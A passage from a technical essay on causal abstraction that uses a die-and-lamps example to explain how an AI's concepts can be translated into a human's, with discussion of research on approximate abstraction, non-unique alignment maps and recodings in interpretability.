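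Their solution is to treat the coarse intervention as a mix of the low-level interventions it covers, weighted by how often each low-level value normally occurs given the variable's causes. Plans 1 and 2 are the cheap ones, and at the first company 40 percent of customers have plan 1 and 10 percent have plan 2. Plan 1 therefore makes up four fifths of its cheap plans, and the chance of a successful claim with a cheap plan is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company sells the two plans in the opposite proportions, which gives 0.26. If the first company has 70 percent of all customers, the overall effect of a cheap plan is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596.

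Xia and Bareinboim build a coarse model that gives these answers by splitting each variable into a part the model keeps and a part it loses. Here the model keeps whether the plan is cheap and loses which cheap plan it is. The lost part becomes a hidden random factor with the weights above. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, if "intervene" has the weighted meaning, the coarse model agrees with the low-level one on every question the coarse variables can express, including questions about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise.

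The coarse model may need extra causal arrows. In the low-level model, the company affects claims only through the plan, but the coarse model also has an arrow from company to claims, because a cheap-plan customer's company indicates which cheap plan they probably have. Xia and Bareinboim prove that their rules add exactly the arrows needed. With these arrows, we can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention without knowing the low-level model. For instance, the 0.596 can be calculated from just the success rate of cheap-plan claims at each company and each company's share of customers.

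They tested the extra arrows on coloured images of handwritten digits, with a coarse variable that recorded only whether an image was light or dark. A neural network whose causal diagram included the extra arrows became more accurate with more data, while one with the ordinary diagram never learned the correct quantity. A network that worked directly on the images also improved, but its error was larger. In another experiment, they used a representation as small as one binary digit to generate images that reflected the effects of interventions. The method from their earlier paper, *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), assumes the condition. It used 16 dimensions for each image and did badly when reduced to one binary digit.

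Under the same reading, "set to even" means setting the die to 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability, so lamp 1 comes on with probability 2/3. This is the translation probability of "high" given "even", applied to an action.

The weights are a reasonable convention, but they may not match a particular intervention. Xia and Bareinboim assume that an intervention picks among low-level values in the usual proportions. If an employer moves its staff to whichever plan costs least, and that is plan 2, claims succeed 10 percent of the time instead of 59.6 percent. They reject several alternatives, such as taking the largest or smallest possible effect. They also consider using the plan each customer would have had anyway, but this gives no guidance for customers who would have had an expensive plan, and the plan a customer would have had is usually unobservable after an intervention.

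In the cholesterol example, the method gives a risk of about 61 percent for medium total cholesterol. This is correct for an intervention that raises LDL in 73 percent of people and HDL in the other 27 percent. However, the risk is 80 percent with a drug that always raises LDL and 10 percent with one that always raises HDL.

### Models that are only approximately right

Few scientific models pass the exactness test, so a realistic account needs to measure how badly a model fails it. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, do this by choosing a distance between coarse states. If the two routes of the exactness test never end more than $\alpha$ apart, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$. In the earlier notation, the requirement is

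$$\max_{I}\; d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(I)})\big) \le \alpha$$

An error of 0 means that the abstraction is exact. When the model has exogenous variables, the maximum also covers all their values. The choice of distance depends on the modeller's interests. For example, a researcher who isn't interested in a variable can give it a weight of zero, so that mistakes about it don't add to the error.

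Beckers and colleagues use a climate model by other researchers as their running example. It starts from wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific and reduces them to a few learned states, one of which matched what climate scientists call El Niño. The coarse model's predictions were informative but not exact, and Beckers and colleagues argue that this is normal in science.

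The worst-case error can be too harsh a measure. Suppose a human models lamp 2 as on when the number is high and off when it is low. This model is right for 1, 3, 4 and 6 and wrong for 2 and 5. If a wrong lamp counts as a distance of 1, its worst-case error is 1, the same as for a model that is wrong about every face.

Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level intervention given a coarse intervention. In their example, someone could in principle heat a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan spreads the heat fairly evenly, so we can give the strange cases little weight. If setting the die to "high" is equally likely to mean choosing 4, 5 or 6, and setting it to "low" is equally likely to mean choosing 1, 2 or 3, the expected error of the lamp 2 model is 1/3.

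Intervention distributions play a similar role to the weights in Xia and Bareinboim's method but come from different evidence. The weights come from how often each low-level value occurs without intervention, while an intervention distribution can come from knowledge of the mechanism that carries out the intervention, as with the heater's fan. When the two differ, only the intervention distribution describes what the action will do. For example, a robot arm aiming for an even number might set the die to 2 in 80 percent of cases and to 4 and 6 in 10 percent each. It would then produce a high number 20 percent of the time, even if the die is fair when thrown.

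Errors in a low-level description can also grow when it is translated into a coarser one. If a die shows 4, a low-level model that predicts 3 gets the human category wrong (low instead of high), while the larger error of predicting 6 leaves the category right. Beckers and colleagues show that the coarse error is at most the low-level error multiplied by the largest ratio of coarse distance to low-level distance. If the error instead comes from approximating an exact coarse model, it carries over unchanged.

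### How far off a translated prediction can be

Suppose the AI predicts the effect of an intervention, and we use the translation probabilities to put its prediction into the human's terms. How far can the result be from the human's own prediction?

The total variation distance $d$ between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. When there are only two outcomes, $d$ is the difference in the probability of either one. For example, if one forecast gives "high" a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.5, then $d$ is 0.2.

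Let $I$ be a low-level intervention and $P_I$ the true distribution over low-level states after it. Applying the two abstraction maps to $P_I$ gives the true distributions over AI states, $P_I^A$, and human states, $P_I^H$. The AI's model predicts $Q_A$ and the human's model predicts $Q_H$. The translation $T$ turns a distribution over AI states into one over human states, using the translation probabilities $P(h \mid a)$ from uncontrolled throws:

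$$TQ_A(h) = \sum_a P(h \mid a)\, Q_A(a)$$

The distance from $TQ_A$ to $Q_H$ is at most the sum of the distances along any path between them, so we can bound it using a path through the truth.

First, the distance between the translation of the AI's prediction and the translation of the true distribution over AI states is at most $d(Q_A, P_I^A)$, the error of the AI's model. Both translations use the same probabilities $P(h \mid a)$, and averaging two distributions in the same way cannot move them further apart.

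Next, compare the translation of the true AI distribution with the true human distribution. Both are averages over the AI states with the same weights, $P_I^A(a)$. The translation uses the old proportions $P(h \mid a)$, while the truth uses the proportions after the intervention, $P_I(h \mid a)$:

$$TP_I^A(h) - P_I^H(h) = \sum_a P_I^A(a)\,\big[P(h \mid a) - P_I(h \mid a)\big]$$

The distance between them is at most the average distance between the old and new proportions.

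The last step, from the true human distribution to $Q_H$, is the error of the human's model. Adding the three gives

$$d(TQ_A, Q_H) \;\le\; \underbrace{d(Q_A, P_I^A)}_{\text{AI model's error}} + \underbrace{d(Q_H, P_I^H)}_{\text{human model's error}} + \underbrace{\sum_a P_I^A(a)\, d\big(P(\cdot \mid a),\, P_I(\cdot \mid a)\big)}_{\text{shift term}}$$

The shift term measures how far the intervention moves probability among low-level states that the AI merges and the human separates. If we compare the translated prediction with what actually happens rather than with the human's prediction, the human model's error drops out and only the other two terms remain.

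Suppose someone sets the die to 2. The AI predicts "even" and the human predicts "low", both with certainty and without error. Under the fair die, "even" translates to "high" with probability 2/3, but the number is now certainly low. The shift term is therefore 2/3, which is the whole error of the translated prediction.

| What someone does | Translated probability of "high" | True probability of "high" | Shift term |
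|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the die | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Throws it until an even number comes up | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Sets it to 1 or 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sets it to 4 or 6 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Sets it to 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Sets it to 5 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The bound is not always tight, because errors can cancel. If someone tosses a coin and sets the die to 2 for heads and 5 for tails, the AI predicts odd and even with equal probability. The translated prediction gives a probability of 1/2 that the number is high, which is correct. The shift term is still 2/3, and once the coin has landed, the translated prediction is off by 2/3 whether it shows heads or tails.

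### Interventions that break the translation

Translation between two accurate models can therefore be poor. In the die example, improving either model would not help, since both are already exact. Neither model's approximate-abstraction error would reveal the problem, because each error measures only how well one model matches the low-level system.

The translation remains reliable under interventions that change how often each AI state occurs but not the proportions of human states within it, such as throwing the die until an even number comes up. It also remains reliable under any intervention that can result only in AI states with a definite translation. If the human cares only whether the die shows a six, setting it to 5 causes no error, because "odd" always translates to "not six". When the AI's model refines the human's, the shift term is zero for every intervention.

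The translation fails for interventions that pick out particular low-level states within an AI category. If an intervention always produces a low-level state that counts as $a$ for the AI and $h$ for the human, the shift term is $1 - P(h \mid a)$. The error is therefore largest for combinations that rarely occur without intervention, which means a nearly certain translation can be the most misleading. Suppose the die is loaded so that 99 of every 100 even throws are high. Translating "even" as "high with probability 0.99" is almost perfect for ordinary throws. If someone sets the die to 2, which is even but low, the same translation is off by 0.99.

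The error also depends on how often someone sets the die. If someone sets it to 2 one time in ten and otherwise throws it fairly, the translated prediction gives "high" a probability of about 0.52, while the true probability is 0.45. The error is 1/15, a tenth of what it is when someone sets the die to 2 every time. An agent that acts often and has a reason to prefer one low-level state, such as the face that is easiest to reach, produces larger errors.

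Some interventions leave the translation undefined. If someone connects lamp 2 to a battery, the AI's state can become "odd, lamp 2 on". That state never occurs when nobody tampers with the lamps, so the formula for the translation probabilities divides zero by zero. For this intervention we can translate from the number alone, since the battery does not affect the die. This requires knowing which parts of the device the intervention does not affect.

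One remedy is to use separate translation probabilities for each way a state can come about. For the robot arm that prefers 2, "even" would translate to "high" with probability 0.2, while for a throw the probability would remain 2/3. People could estimate these probabilities from records of what the arm has done. For a new kind of action, which has no such records, they would have to work out which face the low-level intervention produces and apply the human's abstraction map to that face.

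## Can the same two models be mapped onto the system in more than one way?

So far we have known both abstraction maps. With a real AI system, researchers might discover only that it tracks a two-valued quantity that controls another, and would then have to work out what the two quantities stand for. They could try different maps and keep those that pass the exactness test, but several maps can pass.

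### A swap that leaves the model unchanged

The human's model has one equation: lamp 1 is on when the number is high. If we swap the names "high" and "low", and also swap "on" and "off", the equation becomes "lamp 1 is off when the number is low", which is equivalent to the original. A renaming that leaves all of a model's equations unchanged is a symmetry of the model.

This symmetry produces a second abstraction map. The original map sends 4, 5 and 6 to "high" and a lit lamp to "on". The swapped map sends 1, 2 and 3 to "high" and an unlit lamp to "on". Setting the die to 4, for example, lights lamp 1, and the swapped map translates the resulting state as "low, lamp 1 off". Translating the intervention first gives the same result, because setting the die to 4 becomes "set the number to low", and the human's equation then gives "lamp 1 off". The results also match for the other five faces.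 If people can switch the lamps both on and off, the swapped map also passes this test for those interventions.

The two maps give opposite translations. With a fair die, "even" translates to "high" with probability 2/3 under the original map and 1/3 under the swapped one. If a person asks for a high number, an AI using the swapped map will choose "odd", which produces a high number only one time in three.

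Some asymmetries would rule out the swapped map. With the loaded die, the number is high only 30 percent of the time, so if the human's model includes this frequency, only the original map fits. The available interventions can also rule out the swapped map. If people can connect lamp 1 to a battery but cannot switch the lamp off, the human's model needs only the intervention "turn lamp 1 on". Under the swapped map, connecting the battery would correspond to "turn lamp 1 off", which the human's model doesn't include.

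### Four exact maps

In both models, a two-valued number controls a lamp, so the human's model also fits the part of the device that the AI tracks. If each of the human's variables must come from a single low-level variable, exactly four maps pass the test. The human's lamp can be lamp 1 or lamp 2, and "on" can mean lit or unlit. These choices determine which faces count as "high".

| Faces that count as "high" | What counts as "lamp on" | Probability of "high" given the AI's "even" |
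|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | lamp 1 lit | 2/3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | lamp 1 unlit | 1/3 |
| 2, 4, 6 | lamp 2 lit | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5 | lamp 2 unlit | 0 |

In the third row, the human's "high" and the AI's "even" are two names for the same concept, so we can't use the exactness test to determine whether two models cut across each other or match perfectly.

The same two models can often be mapped onto the system in more than one way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there is no unique map between a given low-level model and a given high-level one. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, one-to-one recodings of the low-level variables also preserve exactness. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is a similar freedom in what words refer to.

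The problem also affects methods that learn coarse variables from low-level data. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* proves that we can recode the values of any learned variable one-to-one and adjust the equations to match without changing any low-level behaviour, even under interventions. If the variable depends linearly on the low-level variables, the only recodings left are to multiply it by a non-zero constant and add another constant. The multiplier can be negative, so the data still do not determine which end of the scale is "high". In simulations with some linear mechanisms, the learned variables had an average absolute correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, a score that would be the same if a variable were reversed.

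### Labelled cases

Suppose someone puts a 6 on the table and tells us that it counts as high. If we already know that the human's lamp is lamp 1, this one case rules out the swapped map. Since 6 is high and lights lamp 1, the equation implies that a lit lamp counts as "on" and that every face that lights lamp 1 is high.

If we do not know which lamp the human means, labelling 6 as high leaves two possible maps, because 6 is both high and even. Also labelling 5 as high rules out "even" and leaves only the right map. Labelling 4 instead of 5 would not help, because 4 is also both high and even. No single label is enough, because each face counts as "high" under exactly two of the four maps.

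Even so, the causal structure greatly reduces the labelling needed. The six faces can be divided into "high" and "low" in 64 ways, and without the human's equation a person would have to label every face to pick out one of them. The equation leaves only four, and two well-chosen labels are enough to decide among those.

In relating human models to AI models, the labelled cases are examples that people have judged, such as training questions with known answers, ratings of an AI's outputs, or an object that a person names while the AI observes it. Each links a human category to the AI's state at that moment.

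The concepts "high" and "even" differ only on 2 and 5, so if the die is weighted never to show those faces, no number of labelled throws will separate them. ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge is difficult for a similar reason. When people cannot observe the answer to a question, they cannot supply the label that would separate a correct translation from one that is correct only on the labelled cases.

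### Matching two models by their structure alone

An earlier paper, de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), considers an agent that replaces its model of the world and must carry its goal over to the new one. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal is no longer clearly defined. De Blanc's proposal uses neither labels on states nor a low-level system.

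De Blanc's models have a finite number of states. The agent's action and the current state determine the probability of each next state. The state the model moves to then determines the probability of each sensor reading. De Blanc looks for a stochastic map $\phi$ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a state in the new model is then the average value of the old model's states, weighted by these probabilities.

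He sets three criteria for the map. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for those names, the map should be a one-to-one renaming. If they are nearly isomorphic, it should be close to one. He justifies this by arguing that two models of the same reality should both resemble it, and therefore each other.

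To measure how well a map fits, de Blanc adds a second map, $\psi$, from the old model to the new one. Starting from a state of the new model, we translate it with $\phi$, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back with $\psi$. The result should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. If $M^x$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $x$, $E$ is the matrix of sensor probabilities, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models, then the two maps should minimise

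$$\sum_x D(M_1^x \,\|\, \psi M_0^x \phi) + D(E_1 \,\|\, E_0\phi) + \sum_x D(M_0^x \,\|\, \phi M_1^x \psi) + D(E_0 \,\|\, E_1\psi)$$

Here $D$ is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the matrix columns. Each divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero only if the two are the same.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It first believes that the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. A simple search for a mapping, run from random starting points, found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent's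 goal was then to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

De Blanc's example has no symmetry problem, because both models share sensors and actions that distinguish left from right and so act as labels. If the agent could instead see only whether it was at an end, and its only action were a step in a random direction, the map that exchanges left and right would score exactly the same as the correct one. The agent could then end up at the wrong end of the corridor.

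The two models of the die cause a worse failure. Suppose the human and the AI share two actions, throwing a fair die and leaving it alone, but share no sensor reading that depends on the number. Each model has two equally likely states, so the models are isomorphic. One map sends "even" to "high" and "odd" to "low", and another does the reverse. Both maps get a perfect score of zero, but both are wrong, because an even number is high with probability 2/3.

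The correct translation probabilities score worse. If both maps use them, translating "even" into the human's model and back gives "even" with probability only 5/9, so "leaving the die alone" no longer leaves the state unchanged. The total divergence is then about 2.35. De Blanc's second criterion leads to this mistake, since it requires a one-to-one map between isomorphic models. But two models of one reality can have the same structure because they track different features that happen to behave alike.

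De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. More computing power would not solve the die problem, because the wrong maps score best.

### Maps that can match anything

The die has few exact maps because we required each coarse variable to come from a single low-level variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without such limits in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their low-level system is a neural network rather than the outside world, and their coarse model is an algorithm the network might be using. The result matters for translation because researchers looking for an AI's world model have to read it from the network.

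The network's activations are the numbers that each layer computes for an input. An alignment map recodes these numbers one-to-one and assigns some of the recoded numbers to each variable of the algorithm. To test the map, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the recoded numbers for one variable from one run into the other, undo the recoding and let the network finish. The test succeeds if the output matches the algorithm's output when the same variable is copied between its runs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of new tests that succeed.

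Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In each layer, there is some set of activations that leads to each possible output.
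- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works roughly like building a lookup table. Because there are only countably many inputs but a layer's activations can take uncountably many values, the map can recode the activations so that each recoded number alone identifies the whole input. Copying a number from one run into another creates a combination that ordinary inputs do not produce. The map can send this combination to any unused activations, and it uses ones that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The match therefore comes from the map and is no evidence of how the network computes.

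The theorem covers only interventions that copy values from other runs, which is also what researchers typically test in practice.

Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps. In their main task, a network receives four vectors and must decide whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The researchers compared three algorithms for a small network with three hidden layers. One computes both equalities, one computes only the first equality and then finishes in a single step, and one copies the first vector.

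With linear maps, the first two algorithms matched much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, they matched almost perfectly in every layer. The accuracy was over 80 percent even in untrained networks with random weights. The third algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, which is about what guessing would give on a task with two possible answers.

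The other main task used Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes. A sentence introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm to randomly initialised models of all four sizes with 100 percent accuracy.

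These random networks do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. The experiments suggest that the problem also occurs when the theorem's assumptions do not hold.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, which they compare to extreme overfitting. It does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. They also note that some networks may not meet the assumptions that layers lose no information and can reach every output. They attribute the third algorithm's poor result to maps too small to fit such a complicated function. With 1,000 training examples, the map fitted those examples with over 99 percent accuracy, but with 1.28 million it did not get above 55 percent.

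The result for names also depends on whether the training and test sentences share names, as they could in the main experiment. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they found no alignment with the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model, but the alignment with the trained model remained perfect.

### Restrictions that make a match informative

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a third task by training a network to use one of two algorithms that give the same answers. In the layer where they trained the network to store the algorithm's variables, a linear map matched the correct algorithm perfectly and the other one only about 75 percent of the time. When they trained the network on the other algorithm instead, a linear map matched the wrong one about 65 percent of the time. Non-linear maps matched both algorithms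 almost equally well. In the Pythia models, too, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance during training more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did.

However, linear maps can miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that concepts often behave like approximately linear directions in a network but seldom reach the ideal that simple theories predict. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but knew of no case where researchers had found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is weak evidence that such variables don't exist, since researchers mostly searched with linear methods.

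Linear maps can also find false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that they can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps increase this risk. In one test, such a map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. But the simplest linear maps, which only rotate the activations, failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility.

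Another possibility is to allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. A map's simplicity is informative, since simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match as the Pythia model learned its task. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues found no principled answer, and they note that researchers had the same unresolved debate about probes, which are small models that read a concept from a network's activations.

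Researchers can also require a map to work on cases unlike those it was trained on. This requirement exposed the false alignment in the random Pythia model, but someone has to guess which differences between cases matter. The original test missed the problem because, although its sentences were new, the names in them had appeared in training.

None of these three restrictions can distinguish "high" from "low" in the die example. The swapped map is as simple as the original and gives correct predictions for every face. If we code the human's states as 0 and 1, the swap is also linear (subtract the value from 1). Only labelled cases, or an asymmetry such as the loaded die, can show which state is "high" and which is "low".

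Labels alone are not enough either, because a map that can be any function can agree with every labelled case and do anything elsewhere. Labels help most when another restriction has already reduced the number of candidate maps, as the equation does for the die. They work only if people choose cases on which the remaining maps disagree. For the die, we can list the four maps and see that labelling 5 and 6 is enough, while labelling 4 and 6 is not. Nobody has such a list for a large neural network, so people could label thousands of examples and still miss those on which the maps disagree.

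## Does the correspondence depend on which low-level description is chosen?

The translation of "even" as "high with probability 2/3" came from a description with a die and two lamps. An electrician might describe the same device by its voltages, and a physicist by the positions of its atoms. If each description led to a different translation, the answer to a human's question would depend on who had written the low-level model.

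Two low-level descriptions can differ in how much detail they include, how they encode the same states, or which events they allow. Differences in detail or encoding leave the translation unchanged if we carry the two abstraction maps over correctly, but a difference in which events are possible can reverse it.

### Adding detail

Suppose a new description also records which way the die is turned on the table. Each number can face north, east, south or west, so the six states become 24. The human and the AI both ignore the direction, so a 4 still gives the pair (even, high) whichever way it faces, and no new pairs appear.

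The argument is general. Let $S$ be the states of the old description and $S'$ those of the new one, and let $r$ send each new state to the old state that it counts as. Assume that every old state has at least one new state behind it. Assume also that both abstraction maps pass through the old description, so that

$$\tau'_A(s') = \tau_A(r(s')), \qquad \tau'_H(s') = \tau_H(r(s'))$$

Any pair that comes from a new state $s'$ also comes from the old state $r(s')$. Conversely, every old state $s$ equals $r(s')$ for some new state $s'$, which gives the same pair as $s$. The two correspondences therefore contain the same pairs.

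The translation probabilities stay the same too if the two distributions agree, meaning that the new states behind each old state have the same total probability as the old state:

$$\sum_{s':\ r(s')=s} P'(s') = P(s)$$

For example, a fair die shows 4 with probability 1/6. Splitting this probability among the four directions, equally or not, leaves the sums in the translation formula unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any abstraction that builds each coarse variable from its own group of low-level variables can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a single variable. A finer description reverses these operations, for example by adding the temperature of the room, describing a lamp by its separate parts, or splitting "4" into four directions. The proof covers all of these because it uses only the function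 $r$.

The correspondence between interventions also stays the same if each intervention in the old description is still realized by at least one in the new description. A finer description adds interventions, such as turning the die on the spot, which counts as "do nothing" in the old description and therefore in both agents' models.

The electrician's description may be neither finer nor coarser than the one with the die. The two still give the same translation if both simplify some third, more detailed description under the same conditions, because each then has the same correspondence as the third.

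The translation can change when one of the conditions fails:

- The electrician might discover that a magnet in the tray prevents the die from landing on 5. The pair (odd, high) then disappears, and "odd" translates to "low" with certainty.
- The old description might have recorded a die tilted between 2 and 4 as a 4. If the new one records the tilt and the human decides that such a die is neither low nor high, the human's map no longer passes through the old description, and the pair (even, neither) appears.
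- The new description might include a hidden weight that makes 2 come up half the time, so the probabilities no longer add up to the old ones.

In all three cases, the old description was wrong or left out something that mattered to one of the agents, and the new translation corrects the old translation.

The proof also assumes that we already know the two maps. If researchers have to search for them, extra detail can mislead them. *Parasite Features* uses a thought experiment to show how a subject's gender can seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural, as in the test described earlier. Suppose a language model gains one more neuron, which takes the value −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same. However, a map can now use a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that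 controls the verb's number. Copying the value along this combined direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man shifts the value along the verb's direction by half of the difference in the new neuron. The extra neuron doesn't affect a map that ignores it, but it adds wrong maps that a search could find.

### How much detail is enough

Now suppose somebody describes the device only by whether the two lamps match. They match for 1, 3, 4 and 6 and differ for 2 and 5. This description is accurate, but it supports neither abstraction map, because no function from "match" and "differ" can return either agent's state. "Match" covers both 3, which is odd and low, and 4, which is even and high. "Differ" covers both 2, which is even and low, and 5, which is odd and high.

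A description that uses the human's own categories, low and high, supports the human's map but not the AI's. To support both, a description must separate any two states that either agent separates. For the die, the coarsest description that does this is the underlying model with four worlds from earlier, whose states are the jointly possible pairs of the induced correspondence. Any description that supports both maps determines the pair, since we can apply the two maps to its state and write down the results. It may contain much more, but the translation does not use the rest. If $P(a,h)$ is the probability of a pair, the formula for the translation probabilities becomes

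$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(a,h)}{\sum_{h'} P(a,h')}$$

Two descriptions therefore give the same translation whenever they give the same pairs with the same probabilities, even if they disagree about everything else. For example, someone might believe that the device contains no die, only a chip that picks one of the four pairs at random with the same probabilities as a fair die. This person would be wrong about the mechanism but would still correctly translate "even" as "high with probability 2/3".

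The mistake matters once somebody acts on the device. A robot arm that prefers to set the die to 2 produces (even, low) far more often than a throw does, and nothing about the chip would lead us to expect this. To cover actions, a description also needs the right probabilities for the pairs after each intervention.

The description that records only whether the lamps match reveals neither agent's state on its own, but it lets us infer one agent's state from the other's. If the human's state is "high" and the lamps match, lamp 2 must be on, so the AI's state is "even". If the human's state is "high" but the lamps differ, lamp 2 must be off, so the AI's state is "odd".

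### Encoding the same states differently

A recoding gives each low-level state its own new label, without adding or removing detail. For example, someone could replace the numbers on the die with the letters A to F. The earlier proof applies, with exactly one new state for each old one, so the correspondence and the translation probabilities stay the same.

Interventions need more care. If $T$ is the recoding, an old intervention $I$ becomes

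$$I^T = T \circ I \circ T^{-1}$$

To carry an intervention over to the new code, we translate the new state back into the old code, intervene there, and encode the result. As the previous section noted, one-to-one recodings preserve exactness as long as we carry interventions over this way. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a small model computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its internal variables store the inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each variable contains a mixture of the two. Rotating the axes back gives each input its own variable. The two versions make the same predictions, but the second is much easier to interpret.

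Exactness therefore doesn't guarantee that each concept still has its own place in the low-level model. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Karim Zaghw, Wieland Brendel and Patrik Reizinger settled when each concept does. They divide the low-level variables into blocks and compute one concept from each block. After a recoding, they want each concept to depend on just one group of variables, and they want it to be possible to change the concept by setting that group to a fixed value.

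Their simplest example shows how both can fail. It has two binary variables, each a concept, which we can take to be the two lamps, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The recoding keeps lamp 2 but replaces lamp 1 with the exclusive or (XOR) of the two lamps, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | New first variable (XOR) | New second variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
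| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the new code describes two lamps with two variables, where the first is 1 if the lamps differ and the second is 1 if lamp 2 is on. After we turn lamp 1 off, the lamps differ only if lamp 2 is on, so the first variable must equal the second. In the new code, "turn lamp 1 off" therefore becomes "copy the second variable into the first". This operation depends on the current state, so it no longer sets a variable to a fixed value.

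Setting the new first variable to 0 is also possible, but it makes the lamps match, so lamp 1 turns on if lamp 2 is on. Someone who mistook the new variable for lamp 1 and tried to turn that lamp off could therefore turn it on instead.

The lamps are also harder to read. Lamp 1 now depends on both variables and lamp 2 depends on the second, so we cannot give each lamp its own group of variables. The abstraction is still exact if we use the carried-over interventions, but the concepts no longer correspond to separate parts of the low-level description.

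The theorem identifies the recodings that never cause this problem. They recode each block using only that block's own values, and may then move variables to new positions. A variable can move only to a position with the same range of values, and we must keep track of where each block has gone. These recodings preserve every abstraction built on the blocks, and any other recoding breaks at least one.

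One direction of the proof is simple. If the recoding treats each block separately, we can undo it block by block and then compute the concept as before. For the other direction, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger consider the abstraction that keeps the full value of every block. If this abstraction survives, we can recover each old block from a single new group of variables. Because the recoding is one-to-one, no two values of the new group can correspond to the same old value. So the recoding must have changed each block internally and then moved it, which is the permitted form.

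A recoding outside this class may still preserve a particular abstraction. The paper gives an example with four binary variables in two blocks of two, where each concept is whether the two variables in its block differ. The recoding flips both variables in the first block whenever the third variable is 1. The first block's new values therefore depend on the second block, but flipping both variables doesn't change whether they differ, so each concept can still be computed from its original block. The theorem characterizes the recodings that are safe when we don't know which concepts people will need.

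The human and the AI need different concepts from the same die, which makes it hard to choose a code. One code could describe a number by its half (low or high) and its place within that half, so that 5 is the second high number. Another could use its parity (odd or even) and its place among the odd or even numbers, so that 5 is the third odd number. The codes are one-to-one recodings of each other, and with a fair die both give the translation probability of 2/3. They differ in which concept has its own variable, which is "high" in the first code and "even" in the second. In either code, working out the other concept takes both variables.

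Which actions look simple also depends on the code. Changing the half from low to high while keeping the place fixed adds 3, which always changes the parity. Changing the parity from odd to even while keeping the place fixed adds 1, which changes the half when it moves 3 to 4 but not when it starts from 1 or 5. An engineer who controls the device by changing one variable at a time would therefore cause different side effects depending on the code.

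The theorem has demanding assumptions. The models must be deterministic, the blocks and their concepts must be known in advance, and interventions must set whole blocks. Every low-level variable must also belong to some concept's block, and the device example doesn't meet this condition because the human's model ignores lamp 2.

Zaghw and colleagues tested an approximate version on autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Each observation consisted of ten numbers generated from two pairs of hidden quantities, and one quantity in each pair served as a concept. The networks compressed each observation into two blocks of two numbers each. They trained one reference network and ten others, and used labelled examples to find out which block of the reference network held which concept. They then changed a concept in the reference network and carried the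 change over to the others, block by block. Many block values corresponded to the same concept value, so they had to add a rule to choose the one closest to the current value.

The transferred changes had errors of at most 1.2 percent of the variance in the data, compared with about 0.8 percent for ordinary reconstruction in the same networks. However, this covers only four of the ten networks, because the researchers excluded the other six before the test for reconstructing the data too poorly. The networks' architecture also matched how the data was generated, which a researcher could not count on with a real AI system.

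### Disagreeing about what can happen

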